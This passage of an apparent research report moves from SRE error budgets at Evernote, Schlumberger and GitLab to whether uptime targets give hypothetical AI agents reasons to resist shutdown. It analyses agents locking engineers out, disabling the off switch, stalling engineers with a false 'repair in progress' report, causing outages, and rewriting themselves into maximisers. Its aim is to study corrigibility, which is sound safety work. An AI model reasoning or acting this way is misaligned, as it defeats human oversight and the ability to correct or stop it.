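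30-day budget = 0.05% × 43,200 minutes = 21.6 minutes

600% of the budget = 6 × 21.6 ≈ 130 minutes

The engineer responsible for the database had spent hours restoring it each time. He showed executives the budget reports and got the staff he needed to redesign the database. The new version answered read requests from extra copies of the data, which cut the load on the main database by half or more. The fault didn't recur in the following quarter, and the budget stayed positive.

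One quarter without a major outage is weak evidence by itself. If major outages occurred at random, twice a year on average, about 61 percent of quarters would have none (*e*<sup>−0.5</sup>). The fall in load is better evidence that the redesign worked.

The budget also missed some of the trouble users had. Evernote measured availability with an outside program that tried the service once a minute and retried after a failure, so it needed at least 75 seconds to detect an outage. When the Userstore kept failing and recovering, users could have serious trouble all morning without any effect on the budget. Thousands of people sometimes complained on Twitter about outages that Evernote had considered small. The company later switched to counting users' own requests.

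Schlumberger, which supplies technology to the oil and gas industry, adopted objectives when it began moving its software from discs to the cloud in 2018. Under its written policy, if a service used up its budget or came close, the team could release only reliability fixes for 30 days. But 18 months into the programme, product managers were still getting used to the idea, as most had always assumed that they must never break the service.

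The clearest success came from a test with early customers. They had to upload a spreadsheet before the software could run a simulation, and the upload worked only 20 to 30 percent of the time. Product managers had heard about the problem, but nobody had measured it. Once SREs compared the success rate with the objective, the business assigned people to fix it, and the rate eventually rose above the target. The upload failed so often, though, that any measurement would probably have been enough to persuade the business, without a finely calculated budget.

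### GitLab's two systems

GitLab publishes much more about its current practice. Each of its groups of developers gets 20 minutes of errors in 28 days. The practice started badly. *Introduce Error Budgets to stage groups*, GitLab's record of its goals for one quarter of its 2022 financial year, reports a score of 21 percent for the goal of getting product groups to 99.95 percent availability.

GitLab's *2026-01* (2026), a monthly report on the budgets, lists several entries below the target at the start of January 2026. The platform insights group was at 99.92 percent, or about 32 minutes, but it handled only 0.01 percent of traffic. Features with no group were at 99.94 percent, or about 24 minutes, and handled nearly 4 percent. When a group overspends, GitLab makes it put reliability before its own features. This can't work for features with no group until someone owns the failing code,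 which is the problem Hidalgo and Singer describe.

GitLab stops some feature work in response to severe incidents, not spent error budgets. Cabrera's *Expands GitLab platform scope on FCL definition*, a change to the company's handbook, applies a "feature change lock" to every incident in the two highest severity categories. Another handbook change, by Leach, has the affected team work only on reliability during a lock. Some staff found this excessive. One, in *Update FCL to state EMs can determine who must take part*, calls it a "sledgehammer approach" because it takes whole teams off their other work, and proposes letting engineering managers decide who must take part.

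The two systems catch different problems. A short outage across the whole site may be serious enough for a lock, but GitLab expects such events to have a mostly negligible effect on a group's 28-day figure. A feature that fails slightly too often will show up in the monthly report, even if it never causes a serious incident. GitLab credits error budgets with helping it deal with availability problems in its website's early years, though it gives no before-and-after figures. It plans to extend them to the separate copies of its software that it runs for individual customers.

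### Small failures and large ones

A separate system for major incidents makes sense if minor failures are poor predictors of them. The reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein argues in *Error budgets and the legacy of Herbert Heinrich*, a post on his blog Surfing Complexity, that this is the main weakness of error budgets. He also thinks developers who run their own code, and are free to spend time making it more robust, don't need a budget to find the problems. But he accepts that a budget may help where developers and operators work separately.

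Heinrich studied thousands of workplace accidents in the 1920s while working for an insurance company. He reported that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury, and concluded that preventing the small accidents would also prevent the serious injuries. Hochstein thinks error budgets rest on the same assumption. Near misses use none of the budget and a major outage far exceeds it, so from week to week the budget mostly reflects minor failures. If minor failures have different causes from major outages, a team can stay within its budget while the risk of a major outage grows.

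He cites four counterexamples from a book by the safety researcher Sidney Dekker:

- The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had six years without injuries or incidents before it exploded in 2010.
- Barnett and Wang (2000) found that airlines with more non-fatal incidents had a lower risk of passenger deaths.
- Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) found that fatal accidents in Finnish construction were fewer when the overall accident rate was higher.
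- Sherratt and Dainty (2017) found more major injuries and deaths at British construction companies with a policy of zero accidents than at those without one.

These cases are evidence against a fixed ratio, but not all of them apply well to online services. A rig's injury record mostly covers everyday hazards such as falls, which have little to do with a blowout. Airlines and builders that carefully report every small incident may have high counts because they take safety seriously. Monitoring software counts failed requests whether or not anyone reports them, so differences in reporting matter less for error budgets. The British study is about companies that aim for zero, and if anything it supports Google's case against a target of 100 percent.

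Safety researchers still disagree about Heinrich's theory. *Detection of Common Causes between Air Traffic Serious and Major Incidents* cites statistical work that confirms it for workplace accidents, and critics who blame poor management instead. *Relationship Between Companies' Responses to Near-Miss Reports and Turnover Intentions of Workers* cites several studies in which companies reduced serious accidents by investigating near misses and acting on them. But near misses don't use up an error budget, so these studies support Hochstein's preference for following up clues, such as a near miss or an offhand remark in a chat channel, at least as well as they support error budgets.

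An error budget can help prevent large outages even if it doesn't predict them. Google attributes roughly 70 percent of outages to changes in live systems. If that holds for large outages too, a team that releases less when its budget is gone should have fewer large outages, whatever the ratio of small outages to large ones. A team with budget to spare can also look for large failures by deliberately breaking parts of its system. Hidalgo doesn't see how anyone can run such experiments without an error budget, and Hochstein agrees that a surplus gives a team room for them.

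This reply doesn't cover dangers that build up without causing errors. The outage caused by Google's quota system developed over weeks but used no error budget until the quota cut took effect. In an interview with InfoQ, Hochstein adds that once a system is fairly reliable, large failures generally come from an attempt to fix a smaller incident, or from a safeguard that interacts unexpectedly with the rest of the system. If he is right, a team that keeps adding safeguards after meeting its target may create new ways to fail. That is a reason to stop at the target regardless of cost or what users notice.

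Companies are unlikely to settle the dispute from their own records. Hochstein argues in *The demon of the gaps*, on Surfing Complexity, that incidents are too few and too varied for anyone to estimate how much reliability work helps. If a company cuts its major outages from an average of two a year to one, and they occur at random, it will still have two or more in about 26 percent of years and may wrongly conclude that nothing has changed.

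### Unspent budgets

The surveys don't report what teams do with unused budget, but GitLab's written rules are more helpful. A group that has used 20 minutes or less should understand where the time went, but it doesn't have to do anything else. GitLab gives an example of two endpoints (addresses to which programs send requests) with 30 slow responses each, the first out of 100,000 requests and the second out of 25,000. The first is at 99.97 percent, above the target of 99.95, and GitLab calls deliberate work to improve it "premature optimization". The second is at 99.88 percent, so the group should look at that one, even though fixing either would save the same amount of budget.

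This is close to how a satiable target should work, because GitLab sees no reason to improve something that is already good enough. But the match isn't perfect, because a group that cared only about its overall target could leave both endpoints alone. Together they have 60 slow responses in 125,000 requests, which means 99.952 percent are fast enough.

Schlumberger's rule was similar. Teams that met their objectives kept releasing every two weeks, and the policy didn't call for faster releases if they had more budget left. At both companies, a team with a surplus may work on other things, and any budget it doesn't use lapses. A satiable target requires no more than that, although Google's engineers went further with Chubby.

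Many teams may not know what level of service is good enough. Only 26 percent of Catchpoint's respondents said their organisations directly checked whether faster applications improved measures such as revenue or customer satisfaction. Without such checks, a team can't easily tell whether its objective is the point where users stop caring about further improvement or just a round number.

Teams also change their objectives. Schlumberger set loose ones for products that were still in testing and often tightened them as the products improved. This is reasonable when the first number was a guess, but a team that raises its objective every time it does well will never have much error budget to spare. Suppose the multiplayer game usually has 500 failed requests in four weeks, with 1,000 permitted. An interruption that adds another 300 leaves it within its objective. If the team has already raised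 the objective from 99.9 to 99.95 percent, only 500 failures are permitted, and the same interruption makes it miss the target.

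## When an uptime goal makes shutdown a loss for an AI

Whether engineers can take a database down for maintenance this week may depend on how much error budget their team has left. Companies now give some of the engineers' work to AI agents, programs that use a language model to choose actions and software tools to carry them out. If an agent had to meet an uptime target, and its own shutdown counted as downtime, switching it off would make it miss the target only if the downtime exceeded the remaining budget.

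### Agents that keep services running

An uptime-serving agent reads a live service's alerts and logs, diagnoses faults, and restarts components, adds machines or restores an earlier version. Microsoft sells one called Azure SRE Agent. In Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, the agent diagnoses the fault, chooses an action, checks permissions, carries out or proposes the action, and checks whether it worked. In one example, a web service's memory use climbs to 94 percent overnight. The agent finds that there was no recent release and that a restart resolved an earlier incident, so it proposes a restart and waits for an engineer's approval.

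Customers can also let the agent act without asking. Microsoft's *Run modes* recommends requiring approval for incidents in live systems, although new response plans let the agent act alone by default. It warns that a restart may cause 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. With a target of 99.9 percent over 30 days, a minute of downtime uses about 2 percent of the error budget, so these agents already give up a little uptime to prevent larger losses.

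Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) reports that the agent covers more than 3,000 of the company's own services. It has processed over 1.5 million incidents and resolved up to half of them without human help. More than half of the organisations in Catchpoint's survey had put AI agents into live use or planned to.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is more cautious. Its Ops Agent proposes an exact operation and the steps to undo it, and AWS promises that "nothing runs until you approve". The agent gained the ability to take such actions on 25 August 2026, according to AWS's *What's new*, and actions that create or change anything are off by default. Google also requires human approval for each of its agents' actions at first, then gives the agents more freedom in stages.

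### What the agents have to achieve

These companies mostly give their agents incidents to resolve. Microsoft's *What is SRE Agent?* and AWS's description of its agent both present faster resolution as a main benefit, and neither description includes an availability target for the agent. Google's engineers count "bad customer minutes", each of which uses up error budget, but Google Cloud says they "obsess over" the average time it takes to limit the harm.

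Microsoft's *Reliability Starter Kit* sets up a small online shop with an agent and an objective of 99.5 percent over seven days. When fewer than 95 percent of checkouts succeed, an alert prompts the agent to investigate and propose a repair. The agent's job runs from alert to repair, and it has no target to protect during that work. People use the error budget to decide whether to release new versions. Microsoft also advises new customers not to begin with a broad "manage everything" goal.

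Some research systems come closer to having a target of their own. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) describes Duru, software that divides graphics processors among AI agents' tasks. Duru aims to finish each task within five times the time it would take with no competition, and it adds a processor only when a task is close to exceeding that limit. Duru is a working controller with a satiable target, but it only adjusts capacity, so the question of its own shutdown doesn't arise. *ORACL* (2026) writes a system's objectives and constraints into a language model's prompt before the model decides how many machines a service needs. An operator could add "keep availability at 99.9 percent" to that prompt.

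The agent in the rest of this section is therefore hypothetical. It has a standing uptime target and can foresee its own shutdown, and at first every minute that people keep it switched off counts as downtime.

### The argument for staying on

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that even a chess-playing robot "will resist being turned off" unless its designers take special precautions. The robot needs no fear of death for this, only a goal that it can't achieve while it is off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point in 2012. He called self-preservation an instrumental goal, one that is useful for achieving many other goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the argument in three steps:

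1. For a wide range of goals and situations, an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it continues to exist.
2. Agents with those goals are therefore likely to try to continue existing.
3. Shutdown would end their existence, so they are likely to try to avoid it.

A language model could reason in much the same way mid-task. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, suggest that an agent planning a task may conclude that the best way to ensure the task gets done is to keep running.

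Thorstad objects that the second step doesn't follow. An agent may have several goals, and one of them may be to respect people's wishes. Staying on could then help with one goal and harm another, so nobody can predict the agent's choice without knowing its goals and how much weight each has. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues separately that if an agent's desires were chosen at random, we should think it no more likely than not that its choices would promote its survival.

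In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) concedes that Gallow's analysis finds no general bias toward survival, but replies that some goals make shutdown a loss even without one. If achieving a goal requires the agent to operate for a certain time, shutting it down earlier lowers the chance of achieving it. An uptime target is an unusually clear case because it covers a period of time. Thorstad's point about competing goals still stands.

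Clark also distinguishes an incentive to resist shutdown from regret about it. An agent has an incentive to resist if it can make shutdown less likely and would gain more than it loses by doing so. If it can do nothing, shutdown is still a loss by the agent's measure, but the agent doesn't resist. An agent that can only restart one web server probably can't make its own shutdown less likely.

Thorstad also examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about outcomes, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Under these assumptions, the agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers the outcome in which it stays on, and try to cause the press if it prefers the outcome in which it is off. It will leave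 the decision to people only if it is indifferent between the two. A bounded uptime target may create that indifference over part of its range.

### Four goals and one shutdown

Suppose the agent runs the multiplayer game for a 30-day month of 43,200 minutes, with a target of 99.9 percent. The budget is 43.2 minutes. Four different goals could all pass for "99.9 percent uptime", with *D* as the month's total downtime in minutes:

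| Agent | Value of the month |
|---|---|
| Maximiser: more uptime is always better | 43,200 − *D* |
| Capped: value rises to the target and then stops | 43,200 − *D*, up to a limit of 43,156.8 |
| Success-or-failure | 1 if *D* is at most 43.2, otherwise 0 |
| Band: success only between 99.9 and 99.97 percent | 1 if *D* is between 13 and 43.2, otherwise 0 |

The capped goal is min(*A*, *T*), as defined at the start of the report, measured in minutes. The band is a strict reading of Google's advice that a target is both a minimum and a maximum, but the band's upper limit is invented.

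The people authorized to switch the agent off now decide to do so for 30 minutes, which also stops the game. The month's total downtime rises from 5 minutes to 35 in one scenario and from 20 to 50 in another.

| Agent | Effect of the shutdown with 5 other minutes | Effect with 20 other minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | Loses 30 minutes | Loses 30 minutes |
| Capped | None | Loses 6.8 minutes |
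| Success-or-failure | None | Success becomes failure |
| Band | Failure becomes success | Success becomes failure |

In the first month, a bounded target works as its supporters would hope. The shutdown leaves the maximiser worse off but makes no difference to the capped and success-or-failure agents.

The band agent needs the shutdown rather than merely accepting it, because the game has been too reliable, with only 5 minutes of downtime. Any interruption of 8 to 38 minutes would benefit the agent, so if nobody arranged one, it would have a reason to cause an outage itself. Google's engineers deliberately caused outages of Chubby, but they had weighed the effects on the teams that used it. By Thornley's theorem, an agent with this goal would press its own shutdown button, which would also take the decision away from people.

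In the second month the shutdown is a loss for every agent, and the success-or-failure agent is now the most dangerous. Suppose each agent could block the shutdown by locking the engineers out, with a 10 percent chance of accidentally causing a ten-hour outage. The maximiser compares a certain loss of 30 minutes with an expected loss of 60 minutes (10 percent of 600), and lets the shutdown go ahead. The capped agent does the same, because it compares 6.8 minutes over budget with an expected overrun of about 58. The success-or-failure agent treats a ten-hour outage as no worse than being seven minutes over budget, so it compares certain failure with a 90 percent chance of success and locks the engineers out.

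The maximiser's restraint depends on how likely the lockout is to cause the outage. If locking the engineers out had only a 1 percent chance of causing it, the expected loss would be 6 minutes, and the maximiser too would lock them out.

### How the cost changes with the budget

An agent would not usually know in advance how much other downtime the month will bring, so the success-or-failure agent would have to compare probabilities. A short derivation, which is a worked illustration and not a published result, shows how much that agent would lose from a shutdown.

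Let *B* be the budget, *d* the length of the shutdown and *X* the month's other downtime, and assume that the shutdown doesn't affect *X*. Without the shutdown, the agent succeeds if *X* is at most *B*. With it, the agent succeeds only if *X* is at most *B* − *d*. The cost is the difference between the two chances of success:

cost = P(*X* ≤ *B*) − P(*X* ≤ *B* − *d*)

Each chance of success is one minus a chance of failure, so this is equal to

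cost = P(*X* > *B* − *d*) − P(*X* > *B*)

The result is the probability that other downtime falls between *B* − *d* and *B*. The shutdown changes whether the agent succeeds only in those months, because with less downtime it would succeed despite the shutdown, and with more it would fail even without it.

For example, suppose the agent expects an average of 3 more minutes of other downtime before the month ends, and the chance of more than *y* further minutes is *e*<sup>−*y*/3</sup>. If it has already used 10 minutes of its budget, a 30-minute shutdown leaves 3.2 minutes. The chance that other downtime exceeds that is *e*<sup>−3.2/3</sup>, or 34 percent. Without the shutdown, the agent would have 33.2 minutes left and would almost certainly meet its target, so the shutdown lowers its chance of success by 34 percentage points.

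The last column of the table gives the cost to the capped agent, measured as the average number of extra minutes over budget.

| Other downtime so far | Success-or-failure agent, 5-minute shutdown | Success-or-failure agent, 30-minute shutdown | Capped agent, 30-minute shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | Almost 0 | 1.2 points | 0.04 minutes |
| 5 minutes | Almost 0 | 6.5 points | 0.2 minutes |
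| 10 minutes | Almost 0 | 34 points | 1.0 minute |
| 20 minutes | 0.2 points | Almost 100 points | 9.8 minutes |
| 35 minutes | 28 points | 93 points | 24.6 minutes |
| 40 minutes | 66 points | 66 points | 28.8 minutes |
| 45 minutes | 0 | 0 | 30 minutes |

With ample budget, the success-or-failure agent loses very little from a shutdown. Its loss rises steeply as the remaining budget shrinks towards the length of the shutdown, then falls because the agent is increasingly likely to fail anyway, and reaches zero once the budget is certainly gone. The capped agent's loss never falls as its budget shrinks. Once the budget is spent, every further minute of downtime counts in full, so the capped agent has as much reason to avoid the shutdown as the maximiser.

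The zero in the bottom row is not very reassuring. A success-or-failure agent that has already missed its target has no reason to resist a shutdown, but it also has no reason to repair anything until the next month begins.

Under Thornley's assumptions, an agent that would lose even 1.2 points from a shutdown will try to prevent it if resisting has no downside. The size of the loss matters when resistance has downsides or risks for the agent. If locking the engineers out had a 5 percent chance of causing a ten-hour outage, it would be worthwhile to avoid losing 34 points but not 1.2.

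The agent might also gain by waiting. Suppose there have been 20 minutes of other downtime by day 29, and the budget resets at the end of the month. A 30-minute shutdown that day would remove almost all of the success-or-failure agent's chance of success. Two days later, with a full budget and the same expectation of further downtime, it would lower that chance by 1.2 points. The agent therefore has a reason to delay the engineers, perhaps by reporting that a repair is in progress. The delay would do little harm if they only wanted to install an update, but it could do a lot if they had noticed the agent damaging players' accounts.

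### Permanent shutdown

A budget of minutes is enough for a drill or an update. But if people switch the agent off for good on day 10, the game is down for the remaining 20 days, or 28,800 minutes, about 667 times the budget. Loosening the target hardly helps, since even 90 percent availability allows only three days of downtime.

In the formula, *d* is now larger than *B*, so failure is certain if the shutdown goes ahead. The first probability becomes 1:

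cost = 1 − P(*X* > *B*) = P(*X* ≤ *B*)

An agent that is shut down loses its entire chance of meeting the uptime target, so if that chance was 99 percent, it loses 99 percentage points. If the target resets every month, the agent also misses it in every later month, so shutdown is a loss even for an agent that has already exceeded this month's error budget.

The exception is a target with an end date. If the agent's only goal is to meet the objective in June, switching it off permanently on 1 July does not affect that goal. Real services rarely have such an end date, and engineers may need to remove a faulty agent before then.

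The result also depends on how the goal scores the time after a shutdown. Gunter and colleagues describe an agent, from earlier work by Martin and others, whose reward is always negative until it shuts down and zero from then on. That agent shuts itself down as soon as it can. An uptime agent could have a similar incentive if its designers subtracted a point for every minute of downtime and stopped counting once it was shut down, because shutting down would avoid the penalties for any outages it expected. Designers could instead leave authorised shutdowns out of the count, but the measure can then reward an agent for being off.

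### The service's uptime and the agent's own

These calculations all assume that the game stops when the agent does. That is usually false for the agents companies use. Azure SRE Agent, for example, monitors other programs, and a web shop it monitors keeps taking orders while the agent is off.

In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe tests in which the agent's process ended every couple of minutes. They tested ten methods on three demonstration applications while introducing about 60 faults in an hour. Their software called the agent every 120 seconds and stopped it if it was still working after 110 seconds. Each call started a new process, which could read notes left by earlier ones, and the application kept running throughout. The agent was scored on grouping alerts, locating faults and repairing them, so the end of a process lowered its score only if it interrupted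 useful work.

If the target is for the service's uptime, the loss from switching the agent off is the extra downtime without it. Suppose the game has two outages a month, and the agent repairs each in 5 minutes, while on-call engineers need 17, the time allowed per outage in Google's worked example. The game is then down for 10 minutes a month with the agent and 34 with the engineers.

| Who looks after the game | Monthly downtime | Loss to a maximiser | Loss to a capped or success-or-failure agent |
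|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 10 minutes | – | – |
| Engineers on call | 34 minutes | 24 minutes a month | None |
| An equally good replacement agent | 10 minutes | None | None |

The maximiser would accept permanent shutdown only if its replacement were at least as good. The two agents with bounded targets would accept any replacement that met the target, and 34 minutes is within the budget of 43.2. This is the strongest case for a bounded target, because it covers permanent shutdown as well as short interruptions.

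It also depends on having budget to spare. If 20 minutes had been used before the handover and both outages were still to come, downtime would total 30 minutes with the agent and 54 with the engineers, and the success-or-failure agent would again lose everything. The number of real outages also varies from month to month, so slower repairs would usually raise the chance of missing the target at least a little.

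Whether an agent counts shutdown as a loss also depends on how well it thinks its replacement would do. In the tests by Tian and colleagues, the best method scored 41.3 out of 100. Five of the nine methods that used one of the two language models left users worse off than if nobody had done anything. Tian and colleagues chose inexpensive models and an unusually heavy load of faults, so the results are weak evidence about the best agents available. But an agent that cared only about the service, and knew that it was making things worse, would have a reason to want to be switched off. If it overestimated its own skill, it would instead expect its absence to cause outages and would count the shutdown as a loss.

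The target could instead be for the agent's own uptime. A company that sells an agent might well promise customers that the agent itself will be available 99.9 percent of the time. *The CASE Framework* (2026) argues that an agent's reliability includes the quality of its decisions and whether it completes its tasks, as well as its availability. If the promise of availability became the agent's goal, the agent would miss its target even if a human replacement kept the game running perfectly. A second copy of the agent might satisfy the promise, depending on whether the wording refers to a particular running program or to any program that does the job.

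Even when the uptime target applies to the service, one kind of authorised shutdown is still a loss for the agent. If the game's owners decide to close it, no replacement can keep it available, and an agent whose goal is 99.9 percent uptime will miss that goal every month from then on.

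## Why a bounded target may not be enough

An agent with a bounded uptime target loses almost nothing from a short shutdown while it has plenty of error budget left, according to the formula in the previous section. That calculation covered a single decision and held the month's other downtime fixed. A bounded target restrains an agent much less if the agent can also add machines, rewrite its own software or plan for next year.

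### Certainty has no upper limit

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI told to make a million paperclips and then stop. He argues that it may well carry on, because a reasonable agent never assigns exactly zero probability to having failed. It might have miscounted, so counting again has a slightly higher expected value than halting, and the AI may keep gathering resources for more checks.

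An uptime target leaves the same gap. A target of 99.9 percent limits how much uptime the agent values, but not how sure the agent wants to be of reaching it. For the success-or-failure agent, the expected value of a month is the chance that the multiplayer game meets its target, so raising that chance from 99 to 99.9 percent is a gain:

gain = 0.999 − 0.99 = 0.009

Spare machines or a second monitoring system might provide part of this. But suppose hardware faults account for only 0.1 percentage points of the 1 percent risk, and the other 0.9 come from the possibility that engineers will switch off the agent and the game for longer than the budget allows. Spare machines could then remove at most 0.1 points of the risk. Disabling the off switch would raise the agent's chance of staying within the budget to 99.9 percent, even though nobody has yet decided to use the switch.

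The best reply is that the risk of adding a safeguard can easily outweigh gains this small. Most outages follow a change, and every new safeguard is a change. Suppose that installing one carries a 0.1 percent chance of an outage long enough to use up the budget. An agent with a 99 percent chance of meeting its target should accept a safeguard that adds 0.9 points. At 99.9 percent, the next tenfold cut in risk adds only 0.09 points, so the agent should stop. But disabling the off switch passes the same test, because it adds 0.9 points and risks only 0.1. A more skilful agent would also cause fewer accidental outages, so this restraint weakens as agents improve.

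Designers could ask for less certainty instead, such as a 95 percent chance of meeting the objective. *A Little Puzzle about Termination* objects that the agent could never be fully certain it had reached the required probability, so it would start checking whether it had. This seems avoidable if the goal refers to the agent's own current estimate, which the agent can read directly. But then the agent has a reason to protect the estimate as well as the service.

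### A satisficer may act like a maximiser

Stuart Armstrong considers an agent of roughly this kind in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). His satisficer only needs its expected result to reach a set level. If the level is nine paperclips, it is enough for the agent to be 90 percent sure that it has built ten (0.9 × 10 = 9), and it does not need to recount them. This answers Bostrom's objection, but the agent may still use extreme means to reach its level.

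A maximiser with the same goal always takes the action with the highest expected result, so it can't do worse by that measure:

expected result with a maximiser in charge ≥ expected result with a satisficer in charge

If a satisficer has any plan that meets its target level, handing the job to a maximiser will meet it too, unless other agents penalise the maximiser for being one. For an agent that can rewrite its own code, becoming a maximiser may be the simplest plan. The game's agent could instead leave its own code unchanged and install a separate program that keeps uptime as high as possible by any means. That program might keep running after engineers had switched the agent off.

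BruceyB, a commenter on the post, describes a case in which a satisficer needs to change. Sally, who wants an expected nine paperclips, is on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and then ten if she refuses the nine. Sally knows that she would take the nine, because nine is enough:

as a satisficer: ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

as a maximiser: ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

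Sally rewrites herself as a maximiser before the toss because only a maximiser reaches her level. An uptime agent would be in the same position if it foresaw that its own easy-going choices later in the month would make its expected uptime, as calculated today, too low.

One objection is that being allowed to become a maximiser gives a satisficer no motive to do so, since it gains nothing if its present plans already reach the level. Armstrong answers that it may fall short of the level as a satisficer but would reach it as a maximiser. Other commenters prefer to change what the agent values. If ten paperclips are worth no more to Sally than nine, she expects 8.5 whether or not she rewrites herself, so she has no reason to do it. If having more than ten were worth nothing to her, she would have a reason to avoid creating a maximiser, which might make too many.

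Armstrong accepts this, but points out that an agent with a capped value already maximises a bounded quantity. It still wants the best possible chance of reaching the cap, so Bostrom's problem returns. Designers of an uptime agent therefore have two flawed options. Setting a level for expected uptime allows extreme means, while capping the value of uptime gives the agent a reason to use them whenever they improve its chances even slightly.

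The discussion under the post also considers an agent that must never let its expected result fall below the level again. Such an agent could avoid all new information so that nothing would lower its estimate. An agent with an uptime target would do this by no longer reading its monitoring data.

### What the theorem on power-seeking assumes

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) starts from the number of outcomes an agent can bring about. An agent that stays on can usually reach many more than one that is off. The paper's results cover several kinds of agent, including satisficers that pick at random from all the options whose expected value reaches a threshold.

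A small example shows why a modest threshold doesn't help. Suppose an agent can end up off or in one of three different situations in which it is on. Give the four outcomes four different values, and consider every way of shuffling the values among them. If only the best outcome reaches the threshold, "off" is the best in a quarter of the arrangements. If the best two reach it, "off" qualifies in half of the arrangements, but the agent then chooses it only half the time. With *k* acceptable outcomes, the average chance of ending up off is

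(*k* / 4) × (1 / *k*) = 1/4

A less demanding target makes no difference to this average.

The general theorem has three conditions:

- Staying on must offer several copies of what shutdown offers. A copy is a set of outcomes that becomes identical to the shutdown set when some of the outcomes swap labels.
- The agent's way of choosing must be retargetable. Roughly, if two outcomes swap values, the agent's chances of choosing them must swap too. Any rule that looks only at expected values meets this condition.
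- The range of goals under consideration must include all the shuffled versions of each goal.

If there are *n* copies, then among the shuffled versions of any goal, those that favour staying on outnumber those that favour shutdown by at least *n* to one. Having more options when staying on is not enough for the theorem to apply. For example, if shutdown leads to one certain outcome and staying on offers only two gambles between two other outcomes, neither gamble is a copy of the certain outcome.

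The strongest reply rests on the third condition. The theorem is about how many goals favour staying on. It does not predict what an agent with one particular goal will do, and nobody will choose an uptime target by shuffling values. When the target is known, it is better to work out the agent's preferences directly. A capped agent loses nothing by handing control to engineers who can meet the target, however many shuffled goals would favour staying on.

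An agent that loses nothing by being shut down may still not comply with a shutdown order. Suppose it finds a hundred acceptable plans, and it lets the engineers switch it off in only one of them. If it picks at random, it complies 1 percent of the time. A bounded target can make shutdown acceptable, but the designers also need a rule for choosing among acceptable plans.

They may not know the agent's goal, either, because training doesn't write a goal into an AI directly. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended the argument to trained agents in 2023. They assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned each of the goals that would have done best in training, and show that most of these goals can favour avoiding shutdown in a new situation. Thorstad rejects the assumption. He argues that AI systems learn general features, such as what theft is, so an agent that has learned not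 to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never met one. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, he extends the criticism to Turner's theorems, which he thinks don't establish what the argument for catastrophe needs.

### A target that starts again every month

Making a million paperclips is a task that ends, but an uptime objective starts again each month, or applies continuously if it uses a rolling window. An agent that cares about every future month has reasons to make sacrifices that would be pointless for an agent that cares only about the current one.

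Suppose that taking control of the off switch would cause a long outage and make the agent miss this month's target, but would raise its chance of success in every later month from 99 to 99.9 percent. The agent gives up 0.99 now and gains 0.009 a month:

months needed to break even = 0.99 / 0.009 = 110

An agent that expects to run for ten years and values all months equally would therefore take control. If it discounts the future, the result depends on how steeply. If each month is worth a fraction γ of the one before, all the later months together are worth γ / (1 − γ) months. At γ = 0.9 that is 9 months, and the gain is 0.081, less than the 0.99 the agent gives up. At γ = 0.995 it is 199 months, and the gain is 1.79, which is more than it gives up.

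A long future also gives the agent more to lose. At γ = 0.995, the later months are worth about 197 expected successes. A 1 percent chance that the engineers notice the tampering and scrap the agent without an equally good replacement lowers its expected total by 1.97 successes, more than it gains by tampering. An endless goal can therefore make an agent cautious about provoking people. But this restraint disappears once the engineers have decided to switch it off for good, because it then has no later months to protect by behaving well.

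### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a rule for choosing among plans that does not always pick the best one. MIRI, the AI safety institute where she worked, describes it in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, such as the actions people would take and how often they would take them. It ranks the actions by expected value and picks at random from the top share *q*, so a 0.1-quantilizer chooses from the top 10 percent.

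Suppose that the game is failing, and the base distribution is what human engineers would do (the figures are invented):

| Plan | Share of engineers who would choose it | Chance of meeting the target |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the faulty component | 60% | 97% |
| Restore the earlier version | 30% | 98% |
| Add machines | 9.99% | 99% |
| Lock colleagues out and take full control | 0.01% | 99.9% |

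A maximiser always chooses the lockout. The top tenth of the distribution contains the lockout and all the cases of adding machines, so a 0.1-quantilizer locks people out once in 1,000 decisions and adds machines the rest of the time. Its chance of meeting the target is 99.0 percent, compared with 97.5 percent for an agent that imitates the engineers.

Choosing from the top tenth can multiply the probability of any action by at most ten. Taylor therefore proves that the expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times that of following the base distribution, and for a 0.01-quantilizer the limit is a hundred times. The guarantee covers harms that the designers forgot to include in the agent's goal, as long as the people it learns from rarely cause them. *When to use quantilization* explains that a teacher may leave some possible failures out of the goal, but shouldn't leave out mistakes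 that the teacher often makes.

This is a good answer to Armstrong. Building a maximiser may be an excellent way to satisfice, but if people hardly ever do it, a quantilizer will hardly ever do it either. The same goes for Bostrom's endless checking. Whether it answers Turner and Tadepalli depends on the base distribution, because their results also cover quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution, in which every plan is equally likely. A base distribution drawn from human behaviour can break the second condition, because a plan that people almost never choose remains unlikely even when its value rises.

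Quantilizing helps much less with the monthly target. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If the game's agent faced the choice in the table once an hour for 30 days, it would make 720 decisions, and the chance of at least one lockout would be 51 percent (1 − 0.999<sup>720</sup>), compared with 7 percent for the imitator. People can also undermine the guarantee by discarding dull plans and rerunning the agent until it produces an impressive one, because impressive plans may be dangerous much more often than plans in general.

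### Agents that meet a constraint

Jobst Heitzig's SatisfIA project tries to avoid maximisation altogether. Its *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes agents whose goals are constraints, called aspirations. The agent looks for ways to meet the constraint, then chooses among them using explicit safety criteria rather than at random.

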